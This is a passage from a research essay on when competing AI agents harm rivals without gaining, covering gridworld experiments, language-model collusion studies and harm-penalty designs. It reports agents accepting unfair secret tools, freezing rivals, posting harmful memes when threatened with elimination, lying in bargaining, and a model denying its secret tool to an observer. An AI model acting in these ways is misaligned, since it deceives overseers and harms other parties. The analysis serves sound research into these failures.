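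The agents' training history also matters, so the designer could train some agents only in the separate fields and others first in an ordinary game where tagging increases an agent's return, then in the separate fields. The first group would show whether harm appears without any reward for it, and the second whether agents keep tagging after it stops being useful. When two actions earn the same return, further training gives the agent no clear incentive to switch, so the habit could last a long time.

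Slightly lowering the reward for using the harmful beam would then make this a test for spite, since an indifferent agent that has learned the lower reward should stop using it.

None of the experiments above meets all these conditions.

| Experiment | Is harm worth nothing to the agent? | Is there a matched harmless action? | Training and exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, abundant apples | No, firing costs picking time | No | 40 million steps, 10% random actions |
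| Fanti, first two-agent variant | Unclear, a kill may free up healing items | Swings at empty space, but not counted separately | 10 million steps, mostly judged by eye |
| Dasgupta and Musolesi, punishing cooperators | No, it costs 10 points | No | 2,000 episodes repeated 20 times, 20% exploration |
| Caftory and colleagues, Harvest | No, a tag can win apples | No | Five runs |
| *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* | Little private gain, but the effect on the group is unclear | No | Shots tracked through training, hits not separated |

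In the button game that Hughes and colleagues used to study inequity aversion, selfish agents gained nothing by using the button to destroy a neighbour's apples, and they never did so. But if going to the button took time away from picking, they had a selfish reason to avoid it.

Fanti's first two-agent variant would need the fewest changes because attacking already takes no time there. A researcher could give each agent its own healing items, stop the opponent from fighting back, and add a dummy that is just as easy to reach. Counting the attacks on each target would then show whether the agents preferred to hit each other or simply hit whatever was in front of them.

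## How language-model agents treat rivals

A language-model agent is a program in which a model trained on large amounts of text reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. The agents in the experiments below did not learn during the contest. They received the rules and an instruction, and the rest of their behaviour came from earlier training. Random exploration might explain a pointless attack by a gridworld agent, but it can't explain one by these agents, although the models do choose their words with some randomness. Unless designers train the model further, they have no reward from which to subtract a harm penalty and can change only the instruction, the rules and the feedback.

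Four studies give some idea of how language-model agents treat rivals. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, pairs of agents could accept a secret advantage over the other players. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) told debating agents that losers would be removed. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for upvotes by posting memes, some of them harmful. By contrast, the agents in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) learned to spare each other.

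| Study | Models | Instruction | Possible gain from harm | Harm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools*, Cleanup game | Four small open models | Game rules, plus an optional secret tool | Apples that a frozen rival can't pick | Rivals' lost apples | Same game without the tool |
| Ma and colleagues | Groups of four or ten leading models | Do the task, but only one agent wins | Becoming the winner | Hostile or boastful language | Ordinary debate |
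| Sakib and colleagues | Ten models from four families | Reach a score target or be eliminated | Upvotes | Harmful memes shown to an audience | Same events without the pressure |
| Yao and colleagues | Gemini Pro | Maximise total payoff over ten rounds, with advice to cooperate | A larger share of a resource | A smaller share for the rival | Instruction to consider one round only |

### Suppressing rivals without gaining

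The clearest case of harm to rivals comes from the text version of Cleanup. Four agents play for 30 steps, earn one point per apple, and can hit an adjacent player to freeze it for five steps. Partway through a run of 20 games, the experimenters offered one agent either a private channel to a partner or private strategic hints for both of them, and described the tool as unfair to the others. The tool worked only if the partner also accepted it, and it changed what the two agents could read but not the rules or rewards.

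The average scores per game were as follows.

| Tool | Allied pair, before and after | Other pair, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel | 6.79, then 5.87 | 5.54, then 0.32 |
| Private hints | 6.35, then 6.61 | 6.19, then 0.06 |

In games without a tool, the players in the right-hand column scored slightly more in later games than in earlier ones. Neither change for the allied pair was statistically significant. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools* concludes that the harm came mainly from suppressing the victims rather than from gains to the colluders. The four players' combined score fell by about half in both cases, so no other player gained most of what the victims lost. This resembles late tagging in the foraging example.

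The allies probably disabled the players who kept the allies' own apples growing, which may explain why they gained so little. Before the private channel opened, the future victims spent 31% of their actions cleaning the river, and the future allies spent 3%. Afterwards the victims almost stopped cleaning, and the allies did not take over. The alliance with private hints included an agent that cleaned more. That pair kept spending about 12% of its actions on cleaning, and its score held up. The two conditions also differed in the tool and in when the experimenters offered it, so cleaning may not fully explain the difference.

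About 65% of the allies' actions were attempts to freeze someone, both before and after the private channel opened. After it opened, they probably wasted fewer attempts on each other and aimed more of them at the same victims. Six well-timed hits are enough to freeze a player for a whole 30-step game. These small models already attacked at this high rate without an alliance, and each attempt used a step they could have spent walking to an apple or cleaning the river.

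The researchers report that both alliances built up higher cumulative scores than the same pairs did in games without a tool. But the allies with the private channel gained their lead in the games before they had it. Once they had it, they averaged 5.87 points, against 5.96 for the same pair without a tool. The allies with private hints averaged 6.61, against 5.62 without a tool, so they may have benefited. The study has only three runs per condition, and the researchers treat their significance tests as exploratory because games within a run affect one another.

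The same tools had nearly the opposite effect in Liar's Bar, a card game in which players bluff about their cards and the next player may challenge them. With the private channel, the allies' average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game, while the other players' scores barely changed, from 2.99 to 3.06. The allies mostly agreed not to challenge each other, and their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%. On a scale where 1 means identical scores, equality fell from 0.74 to 0.60 in Liar's Bar and from 0.94 to 0.67 in Cleanup. This measure alone does not show that the allies raised their own scores in Liar's Bar but mostly lowered their rivals' scores in Cleanup.

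### What the instruction changes

In an ordinary multi-agent debate, several models propose answers to the same question, read one another's proposals and try again. Ma and colleagues added a survival instruction, telling the agents that the discussion was zero-sum, that only one agent could win, and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They also told the agents that completing the task still came first.

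Another model then scored every answer for four kinds of behaviour that the study groups together as over-competition: flattering the judge or other agents, using inflammatory language, exaggerating the value of one's own work, and belittling opponents. In groups of four, the survival instruction raised the average score from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual search questions, from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions, and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.24 to 0.20, and the factuality of the persuasive essays fell from 0.50 to 0.26.

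Only belittling is clearly aimed at a rival, and agents did it less than they boasted or used inflammatory language, so the combined score overstates how hostile they were to one another. In this game, an insult harms its target only if it sways the evaluator, which also helps the speaker, since only one agent can win. The experiment shows that a survival instruction makes agents behave worse, but it can't show that they harm rivals without gaining from it.

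The kind of judge had a large effect on over-competition. A fair judge gave advice and commented after every round on qualities such as correctness, clarity and novelty. With this judge, the over-competition score fell from 1.18 to 0.71 on persuasive essays and from 1.15 to 0.55 on research questions. Having agents vote on the worst proposal also lowered the score. A judge that favoured particular agents whatever they wrote encouraged flattery. The agents seem to have adapted to whatever the evaluator appeared to reward. On the search questions, however, accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.10 with the fair judge. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made agents converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search needs.

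The survival instruction combines a claim that the game is zero-sum, a single prize and a threat of removal. Sakib and colleagues tested the parts of a similar instruction separately. In their simulation, an agent reads about a real viral event, chooses a meme and an online community to post it in, and earns "karma", which stands for upvotes. The harmful memes include slurs, mockery of disability or religion, invented claims presented as fact, and calls for violence framed as jokes. The full-pressure instruction raised the share of harmful choices by an average of 14.8 percentage points across ten models.

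To find out which part of the instruction was responsible, they ran three of the models on the same 33 events with the same starting conditions.

| Change to the instruction | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demand maximum karma, with no target | −2.0 | −12.2 to 8.2 |
| Add threatening language only | −3.0 | −10.1 to 3.0 |
| Double the karma target, with no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to 8.2 |
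| Add elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | 1.0 to 17.3 |

Only the elimination rule, under which the loser gets shut down, had a clear effect. The intervals are wide, so the other changes may have had smaller effects. A developer who removes aggressive wording from an instruction but keeps the elimination rule may not have removed the main cause.

An instruction to win can also affect whether agents accept an unfair advantage. The secret-tools study offered its tools to twelve models under the rules of Liar's Bar, and ten of them accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer called the tool unfair. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of private hints from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the private channel. The eight open models did not change their answers. Wording mattered more for the two models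 that had refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from never accepting the private channel to always accepting it when a neutral description replaced the one that called it unfair.

Agents can also follow an instruction towards restraint. Yao and colleagues had two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points to each. If the bids are x₁ and x₂, the first agent receives

2x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁.

When agents were told to consider only the current round, they settled at the equilibrium, where each bids 0.5 and nets 0.5. When they played ten rounds and were told that lower bids would benefit everyone, they approached the best joint outcome. If both bid 0.1, for example, each still gets half the resource but nets 0.9.

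In one round of this game, the first agent had bid 0.1 and its opponent 0.2. The first agent kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage its opponent to match it. If the opponent had repeated its bid, the first agent's most profitable reply for that round would have been about 0.43, which would have raised its own profit by 0.37 and reduced the opponent's by 0.70. An agent with a harm weight above 0.53 would not make that bid, but neither would a selfish agent that expected cooperation to be more profitable later. The instruction also recommended bidding low, so the result shows that these agents can cooperate, but not that they would do so unprompted. In larger groups, they cooperated only if they could see each participant's bids and not just the total.

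### Measuring whether harm paid

To tell whether harm benefited an agent, researchers have to estimate how it would have done without causing harm. Sakib and colleagues did this for a tournament in which all ten models played at once and could see one another's scores. For each agent, they replaced the outcome of every harmful choice with the agent's average outcome from high-quality, harmless humour. By this estimate, nine of the ten agents would have finished with more karma. Gemma3-27B, which chose harmful memes 91.7% of the time, would have finished with 25,048 more, enough to move it from last place to fourth if the others' scores had stayed the same.

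The payoff rules point the same way. A post in the right community earns six times its base value b. A harmful post has a 30% chance of removal, which costs the agent 4b, so its expected return is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b,

against 6b for harmless humour of the same base value. Harmful memes had somewhat higher base values, averaging 850 against 757, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. In all 98 events that the researchers tested, the best harmful meme had a lower expected return than the best humorous one.

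The tournament doesn't show how agents treat rivals, because the harm fell on the audience and the people the memes mocked, not on the competing agents. The useful part for this question is the replacement method, which a researcher could apply to any contest where some actions hurt an opponent.

It has weaknesses even in the original setting. Gemma3-27B's average outcome from harmless humour comes from at most 8.3% of its rounds, and harmless humour may have done unusually well in those rounds. The tournament also reduced karma when several agents posted to the same community. If all ten had switched to harmless posts, they might have posted to the same communities more often, so the gains calculated for each agent alone can't simply be added up.

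Karma may also be the wrong measure of success when an agent faces elimination. Suppose an agent needs 5,000 more karma in its final round. An average humorous meme earns 6 × 757 = 4,542, which is not enough. An average harmful meme earns 6 × 850 = 5,100 if moderators leave it up, which gives the agent a 70% chance of surviving. The harmful meme has lower expected karma, but it is the only one of the two that could let the agent survive. Researchers should therefore measure how harm affected the agent's assigned goal as well as its average score.

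Measuring harm to rivals requires a different kind of replacement, because one attack changes everything that follows. In Cleanup, freezing a player affects who picks apples for the next five steps and how dirty the river gets. A researcher would have to restart the game from the moment before the attack, substitute the best harmless action, and let the game run. Averaging over many reruns would reduce the influence of chance. The changes in A's and B's scores would show whether the attack benefited A and how much it harmed B. In the foraging example, replacing the late tag leaves A with six apples, while replacing the early tag reduces A's total by one.

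The researcher should also replace the allies' attacks together. If two allies freeze the same victim, replacing only one attack makes no difference because the other still freezes the victim. Tested separately, each attack would look both harmless and useless, although together they stopped the victim from playing.

### Three explanations for harm that does not pay

An agent that harms others without benefiting itself may have wrongly expected a gain. It may instead be imitating how people in its training text behave in contests. Or it may be spiteful, meaning that it values its rival's loss. The right remedy depends on the cause. Better information should correct a miscalculation, but it would only help a spiteful agent choose its attacks more efficiently.

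Sakib and colleagues favour miscalculation as the explanation, in which the models start with a prior that edgy content earns more and pressure pushes them towards the option with the highest apparent reward. The agents never saw the payoff formula and had been told only that harmful memes might be removed. Correcting part of their information did not help. When the instruction disclosed a removal risk of 50% instead of 30%, the share of harmful choices went from 30.3% to 36.4% without pressure and from 40.4% to 42.6% with it, and neither change was statistically clear. At that risk, a harmful choice earned 504 karma on average and any other choice 3,076. This counts against a mistake about removal alone but not against miscalculation in general, because the agents may still have overestimated the upvotes.

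The agents also showed no sign of learning from the removal penalty. They chose a harmful meme 63.3% of the time after a removal and 34.5% of the time after a round without one. Some of that gap would appear even if no agent reacted to removal, because the agents that post harmful memes most often also incur the most removals.

Imitation fits some of the same evidence. Most agents chose harmful memes about as often in the first rounds as in the last, so they seem to have had the tendency from the start. They could have copied it from human writing, or learned from that writing a false belief about what is advantageous. The debate results are just as ambiguous. Ma and colleagues compare their agents with people, who also become more aggressive and less constructive when they compete, but agents trying to impress an evaluator would produce similar boasts. Tactics are a plausible explanation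 because the agents improved under a fair judge, which gave them a reason to concentrate on the task.

A preference for rivals' losses can't explain the harmful memes, because the memes did not hurt the other agents' scores. Sakib and colleagues therefore show that language models can do harm that doesn't benefit them, even without spite towards competitors. In Cleanup, all three explanations remain possible. The small models may have predicted that freezing a rival would earn them apples, copied how people play games that include weapons, or acted on a preference for the rival's loss. They may also have played badly.

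The bidding game offers a little evidence against spite. Yao and colleagues fitted equations to the agents' bids and written reasoning, including a weight on other agents' payoffs that works like λ. This weight shrank as the last round approached and dropped almost to zero after an opponent bid too high, so the agents' concern for others looks mostly strategic. The agents also stopped punishing in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone, though a spiteful agent would have had no reason to stop. But they may only have been following the instruction, which described punishment as something to do "in the next round", because no round follows the last.

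Asking agents why they acted would not be enough to separate gratuitous harm from legitimate competitive loss. When models saw 92 of the memes outside a contest, they called 88% of them harmful, but under pressure in the market they mentioned any harm or risk for only 53% of the same 92. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools* found that, after accepting a secret tool, Claude Sonnet 5 denied it every time the instruction said that an observer would see only its public report.

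A better test would give the agent the earlier choice between (6, 4) and (5.5, 2), and tell it both sets of payoffs and that nothing happens afterwards. An agent that had only misjudged the gain from harm should now choose (6, 4). If it still chooses (5.5, 2), the experimenter can keep the payoffs but describe the task as two programs dividing work instead of a contest. The harmful choice should become rarer if the agent was imitating human competitors, and stay about as common if it values the other's loss. The test would show how stable that preference is but not its origin, since a model could also have learned it from human text.

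The experimenter would also need a harmless control, like the dummy in the gridworld test. In this control, the second option would give the agent 5.5 points and the other agent 4, so the rate at which agents pick it would measure error. If agents pick the second option 8% of the time when it is harmless and 9% of the time when it hurts the other agent, little of the 9% can be attributed to spite.

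## Where the views disagree and where the distinction fails

A designer has to give each of the five views definite settings to compare them on the foraging example. In the table below, the view that weighs every loss uses a harm weight of 0.5. The baseline view measures harm against the four apples an ordinary forager would leave B, and uses a weight of 1.5. The need test has no slack. The designer measures B's ability to act after the contest, and the rules ban tagging but don't mention baskets. All returns come from the current episode. "Deterred" means the penalty gives A a reason to avoid the act.

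| What A does | Weigh every loss | Baseline | Need | Ability to act | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forages | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tags early | Deterred | Deterred | Allowed | Allowed | Deterred |
| Tags late | Deterred | Deterred | Deterred | Allowed | Deterred |
| Breaks the basket | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Deterred | Allowed |
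| Tags early, constant-sum variant | Allowed | Deterred | Allowed | Allowed | Deterred |

The views agree only about waiting and foraging. Some of the other entries depend more on the settings than on the view. For example, a weight of 0.2 would allow early tagging, and a slack of 1 would deter it. So two designers who both use weights can disagree more than a designer who uses weights and one who uses rules.

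### The disagreements in the foraging example

**Late tagging** gains A nothing and leaves two apples uncollected. It is acceptable only under the view that protects B's ability to act, which doesn't take scores into account. The disagreement is about wasted value. A designer can check both effects by rerunning the episode without the tag, and then only has to decide whether B's score matters. There is little case for ignoring it in a game about collecting apples.

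Early tagging gains A one apple and makes B lose three. Reruns can confirm these numbers, but they can't show whether A should give up one apple to save B three. A designer who chooses a weight of 0.5 and a designer who allows no slack can agree on every fact about the game and still disagree about how much A should give up for B, because their values differ.

The dispute over **the broken basket** is mostly factual, because it concerns damage that the current score leaves out. A designer can run the next few episodes with and without the basket and count B's apples. If B collects fewer without it and A gains nothing, the weight, the baseline and the need test also deter the act once the returns include later episodes. A disagreement about values remains if B is about to leave the field for good. Breaking the basket then doesn't reduce the apples B will collect, but it does remove B's option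 to use the basket, so it incurs a penalty on lost options but not on lost returns.

In the constant-sum variant, early tagging moves one apple from B to A and wastes nothing. The dispute is about what B could fairly expect, either a certain number of apples (the baseline) or protection from certain banned methods (the rules). The designer could ask players to vote on tagging before they know who will pick faster. Learning which game the players want to play is probably enough for most contests.

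### Games about denying the opponent

In some games, a player wins by taking something away from the opponent. Chess, the earlier example of a problem with protecting options, is one, and StarCraft, a strategy video game in which players build armies and destroy each other's bases, is another. *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft* (2018) reports that an agent trained to raise its in-game score may ignore a chance to attack the enemy base and miss its best opportunity to win.

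The problem appears if the goal of the foraging game changes so that A wins if B finishes with fewer than three apples. Foraging leaves B with four, so A loses. Both kinds of tagging win, but late tagging leaves B with two apples instead of one. Under strict necessity, late tagging is therefore the right choice because it is the least harmful way to win, although it was the clearest case of waste in the original game. A baseline of four apples would penalise A for every possible win.

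Whether an act is gratuitous depends on both its effects and the goal of the contest. The organiser has to decide that goal. Observers can't infer it from the behaviour of trained agents, because an agent will learn to hinder its opponent whenever doing so increases its reward, whether or not the designer intended that.

### Weaker players and harsher means

Suppose A only has to finish with more apples than B. If A is fast, it wins 6–4 by foraging alone, so it doesn't need to tag B. If A is slow, it loses 4–6 by foraging alone but wins 5–3 if it tags B early. Under strict necessity, only the slow A may tag B, although B suffers the same kind of attack in either case.

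This causes a problem in training because every agent starts out weak. If the designer judges what A needs by what A can currently do, tagging will look necessary at first, and an agent that wins by tagging may get too little practice at foraging to stop needing it. The designer could instead judge by what a competent player would need. Both versions of A would then face the same standard, but the slow one might have no permitted way to win.

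Handicaps avoid this choice. In the board game Go, a weaker player can receive free moves at the start. Such games made up 5% of the training of KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). In the foraging game, a head start of a few apples would give the slow A a chance without exposing B to tagging.

A designer can measure how much an agent's need to tag depends on its skill by training agents to several skill levels, with and without the tagging action, and comparing their win rates. Whether weakness excuses tagging is a question about values. In most sports, weaker players must follow the same rules as everyone else in their division.

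### Winning by more than necessary

An agent may care only about winning while its opponent also cares about the margin. Scoring extra points that don't make the win more likely is then avoidable harm, even if the game is zero-sum in points.

Go programs are a real example of agents that aim only to win. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, explain that DeepMind's AlphaGo and its successors maximise their probability of winning without any knowledge of the score difference. When they are ahead, they choose suboptimal moves and often win by a small margin. These narrow wins don't show concern for the opponent, because the programs treat a win by one point the same as a win by 20.

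They are also indifferent between ways of losing. Kierulf's *Wishful Thinking* describes how AlphaGo's play deteriorated in the fourth game of its match against Lee Sedol, a leading professional. Once its chance of winning dropped, it made threats that its opponent could easily refute, and it lost points through some of them. A forager rewarded only for winning would likewise have no reason to avoid tagging B late if it was sure to lose.

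A lead is also insurance against later mistakes, so sparing the opponent can have a price. Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, estimates that price. It models a player's probability of winning as

1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x))),

where α is the player's expected lead in points, x is a number of bonus points, and β measures how settled the game is. Suppose A leads by 10 points and considers giving away five, so that x = −5. At β = 0.5, its chance of winning falls from 99.3% to 92.4%. Near the end of a game β can reach about 10, and A could then give away nine points and still win more than 99.9% of the time. Extra points are therefore insurance in the middle of a game and avoidable harm at the end. The researchers used the curve to make SAI win by more, but a designer could use it to find out when winning by less costs nothing.

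KataGo adds a reward for margin, partly to make the program more useful for analysing human games. With a final score difference of x on a board of width b, its utility is

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b),

where c sets the importance of the score and x₀ is a centring point. On a full-sized board, with c = 0.5 and x₀ = 0, winning by 40 points is worth about 0.2 more than winning by 10. The win itself is worth 2 more than a loss. KataGo would therefore risk a slightly lower chance of winning for a much larger margin, and by its own objective it needs that margin. A designer can make the same extra points necessary or unnecessary by changing the reward.

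A Go player can have a positive expected score and still be more likely to lose than to win, as *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) explains. This happens when a narrow loss is likely but there is a small chance of capturing a large group of stones. Whether pursuing a higher score helps a program win depends on the game. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) trained a Go program on the score difference on a 9 × 9 board. The program was weaker than SAI, another Go program, and lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In several balanced positions, it lost because it tried for a larger lead instead of settling for a narrow win. This was a single training run that stopped improving early, so another run might do better. In the tile-laying game Carcassonne, seeking a larger score difference helped. *On the Evolution of the MCTS Upper Confidence Bounds for Trees*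 (2021) compared two versions of a search program, and the one that did this won 48 of 50 games moving second and 45 of 50 moving first.

Training on both rewards in the same game would show whether winning that game requires a large margin. A designer would still have to decide whether B's wish for a narrow defeat should count. B might also mind losing 51–49 to an opponent that was obviously holding back.

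### Sparing one rival at another's expense

Suppose a third forager, C, joins a larger field, and A can pick six apples on either side of it. If A picks on the left, B finishes with five apples and C with one. If A picks on the right, B and C finish with two each. A gets six either way, so both choices pass the need test as far as A is concerned, and neither breaks a rule. If the rivals' losses count equally, A should pick on the left, because B and C then have six apples between them instead of four. If the priority is to protect whoever has the least, A should pick on the right. The designer has to choose between these standards, because how to compare B's loss with C's can't be settled by experiment.

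Alliances make such conflicts common. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a conquest game in which several players negotiate in private while racing to complete secret objectives. Changing the instructions given to language-model agents raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Only one player can finish first, so each additional win is one that another player doesn't get. An agent that promises to leave one rival alone may have to take territory from another.

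A population with some altruistic agents can do worse than a fully selfish one. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) prove in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* that this can happen, but only if total welfare is a convex function and the altruistic group is large enough. A designer who tests a harm penalty on a few agents could therefore miss a problem that appears only when many agents have the penalty. Testing different proportions of penalised agents would show whether a given game has this problem.

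### Removing a rival now to profit later

In the table, A gains nothing from breaking B's basket. But if B can't collect apples in later episodes, A may be able to pick all ten. A would then gain four apples in every later episode. If each episode counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, that adds up to 4 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 36, and B would lose the same amount.

Counting later episodes, which was meant to protect the basket, here makes breaking it A's most profitable policy, so strict necessity allows the damage. A's gain equals B's loss, so a harm weight deters A only if it is above 1. The slack of 1 that prevented early tagging is far too small, because A would have to give up 36 apples to leave the basket intact. A rule against breaking baskets still works if its penalty is large enough, and so does a penalty on B's lost options. Breaking the basket also fails the "no economic sense"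 test from competition law, because A gains from it only by excluding B.

If another forager, D, takes B's place after two episodes, A gains only 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.81 = 6.84 apples, while B still loses 36. A weight of 0.5 on B's loss deters A again. But if A weighs the returns of everyone else equally, D's gain of 29.16 offsets most of B's loss, leaving a net loss of 6.84, and the threshold returns to 1. Adding a newcomer's gains to B's losses can therefore hide how much B lost.

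By simulating many episodes, a designer can measure how long the damage lasts and how soon a replacement arrives. But the designer chooses the discount factor, and if no replacement arrives, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.5 per episode would cut A's gain from 36 apples to four. Whether a competitor may win a market by putting its rival out of action is a question about values, and designers shouldn't let the length of the simulation decide it by accident.

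### How an opponent can exploit a harm-averse agent

An opponent that knows about the penalty can use it against A, for instance by arranging to suffer a loss when A gains. If the rules ban tagging and A has a harm weight of 0.5, B could commit to throwing away all its apples if A takes more than three.

| What A does | A's return | B's return | A's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes six, without the threat | 6 | 4 | 8 |
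| Takes six, and B carries out the threat | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stops at three | 3 | 7 | 6.5 |

A stops at three, and B finishes with seven apples instead of four without throwing any away. If A were selfish, it would take six regardless, so B gains only because A is trying not to harm it.

B can also overstate its losses. If A relies on B's reports and B claims that each apple is worth three points to it, B appears to lose 18 points when A forages, while A gains six. A's gain is 1/3 of B's reported loss, below the weight of 0.5, so A leaves all ten apples to B. *Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (2016) shows that a participant can also gain from misreporting under an egalitarian fair-division rule, by understating the value of its own share and overstating the value of what it concedes.

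The views differ in how much protection they give A:

- Slack limits the damage. With a slack of 1, A gives up at most one apple per episode, whatever B threatens or claims.
- A baseline of four apples resists exaggeration, because foraging leaves B exactly at the baseline however much B claims an apple is worth. It doesn't resist threats. At a weight of 1.5, taking six apples scores 6 − 1.5 × 4 = 0 if B then throws away its own four, so B could hold A to a single apple.
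- A rule against tagging ignores anything that B does to its own apples. Rules that don't separate blame are weaker, and GT Sophy gave way to approaching drivers when every collision counted against it.
- If A must protect B's later options, B can threaten to break its own basket.

If the designer excluded losses that B inflicts on itself, the penalty would also leave out the apples B loses by running away from an aggressive A.

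### Experiments on exploitation

Agents trained to care about everyone's reward are easy to exploit, at least in simple games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to divide coins. In each round, each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other. The players know only part of what determines these values, so they exchange messages before each proposes a split. They earn the most points in total when the player who values the coins more takes them all.

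| Pairing | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 each |
| Two agents trained on their own reward | 27.5 each |
| One of each | 17.5 for the agent trained on the sum, 50.6 for the other |

Training an agent on the sum of both players' rewards is the same as using a harm weight of 1. It nearly doubled both players' rewards when they shared this objective, but against a selfish opponent, an agent trained this way did worse than a selfish agent would have.

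Piche and colleagues also trained a small model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to misstate which player valued the coins more, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock in the hand game that determined the values. It then asked for a larger share, and GPT-OSS-120B conceded. These false claims closely resemble B's overstated losses, although GPT-OSS-120B had no harm penalty.

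In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one model to influence how another model learned. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and each earned 1 point per round. The influencing agent earned 3.96 while its opponent earned 0.10. The opponents were selfish learners, so the result shows that learning itself can be exploited but is little evidence about harm aversion. The researchers also considered a more relevant variant, in which the influencing agent's reward was the sum of both payoffs. The equilibrium then shifted to one where the influencing agent cooperated and its opponent defected. All these agents used a single small model.

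Willingness to help may also invite free-riding in larger groups. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.2 play a game in which everyone loses unless one player volunteers to take a loss. The agents first announced what they would do. They went back on 10% of their announcements in the first round and 33–38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the agents learned to rely on others who had shown they would volunteer.

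False claims appear in bargaining too. *EvoEmo* (2025) found that seller agents optimised for payoff invented deadlines and made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models made up alternative offers. But showing distress or anger doesn't always help. *Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) assigned emotions to buyers and sellers. Fearful buyers paid less than happy ones, but angry buyers reached a deal only 0.39% of the time, against 28.91% for happy buyers. None of these buyers or sellers had a harm penalty that the other side could target.

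Reciprocity is the best-tested defence. Lerer and Peysakhovich built agents that begin by cooperating, respond to exploitation and later forgive (*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, 2017). Eccles, Hughes and colleagues showed that reciprocating agents could get selfish learners to cooperate, even in five-player games (*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2019).

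Piche and colleagues adapted this idea to language models with a method called Advantage Alignment. During training, it multiplies a running total of how well the agent has recently done by an estimate of how much an action helps the opponent. Training therefore favours actions that help the opponent when the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the opponent when the agent has done badly. This works like a harm weight that turns negative after bad treatment.

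Two agents trained this way earned 41.6 each in the coin game. Against a selfish agent, they earned 26.2 to its 30.0, far more than the 17.5 that agents trained on the sum had earned. A new agent trained to beat this method's agents learned to cooperate instead. They were less considerate towards agents trained on the sum, earning 44.9 to the others' 37.1. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however, two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and attempts to train a different model family failed.

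Reciprocity protects agent A by letting it harm agent B, so the designer again has to separate needed punishment from excess. Reruns with shorter punishments could show how short a punishment can be and still deter B.

None of these experiments trained an agent with a harm penalty for a contest and then trained an opponent to abuse it. A modest version of the foraging game could do so:

1. Train one version of A under each of the five views, and a selfish version for comparison.
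2. Fix A's policy and train a new B that can throw away its own apples and report false values.
3. Train a second B that can do neither, and compare how many apples each B takes from each version of A.

If the better-equipped B gains only against the penalised versions of A, it is exploiting the penalty. The difference in A's apples would show how much A loses through each kind of restraint when its opponent is dishonest. How much of that loss a designer should accept to protect honest opponents is a question about values, but the answer should also depend on how many dishonest opponents A is likely to meet.
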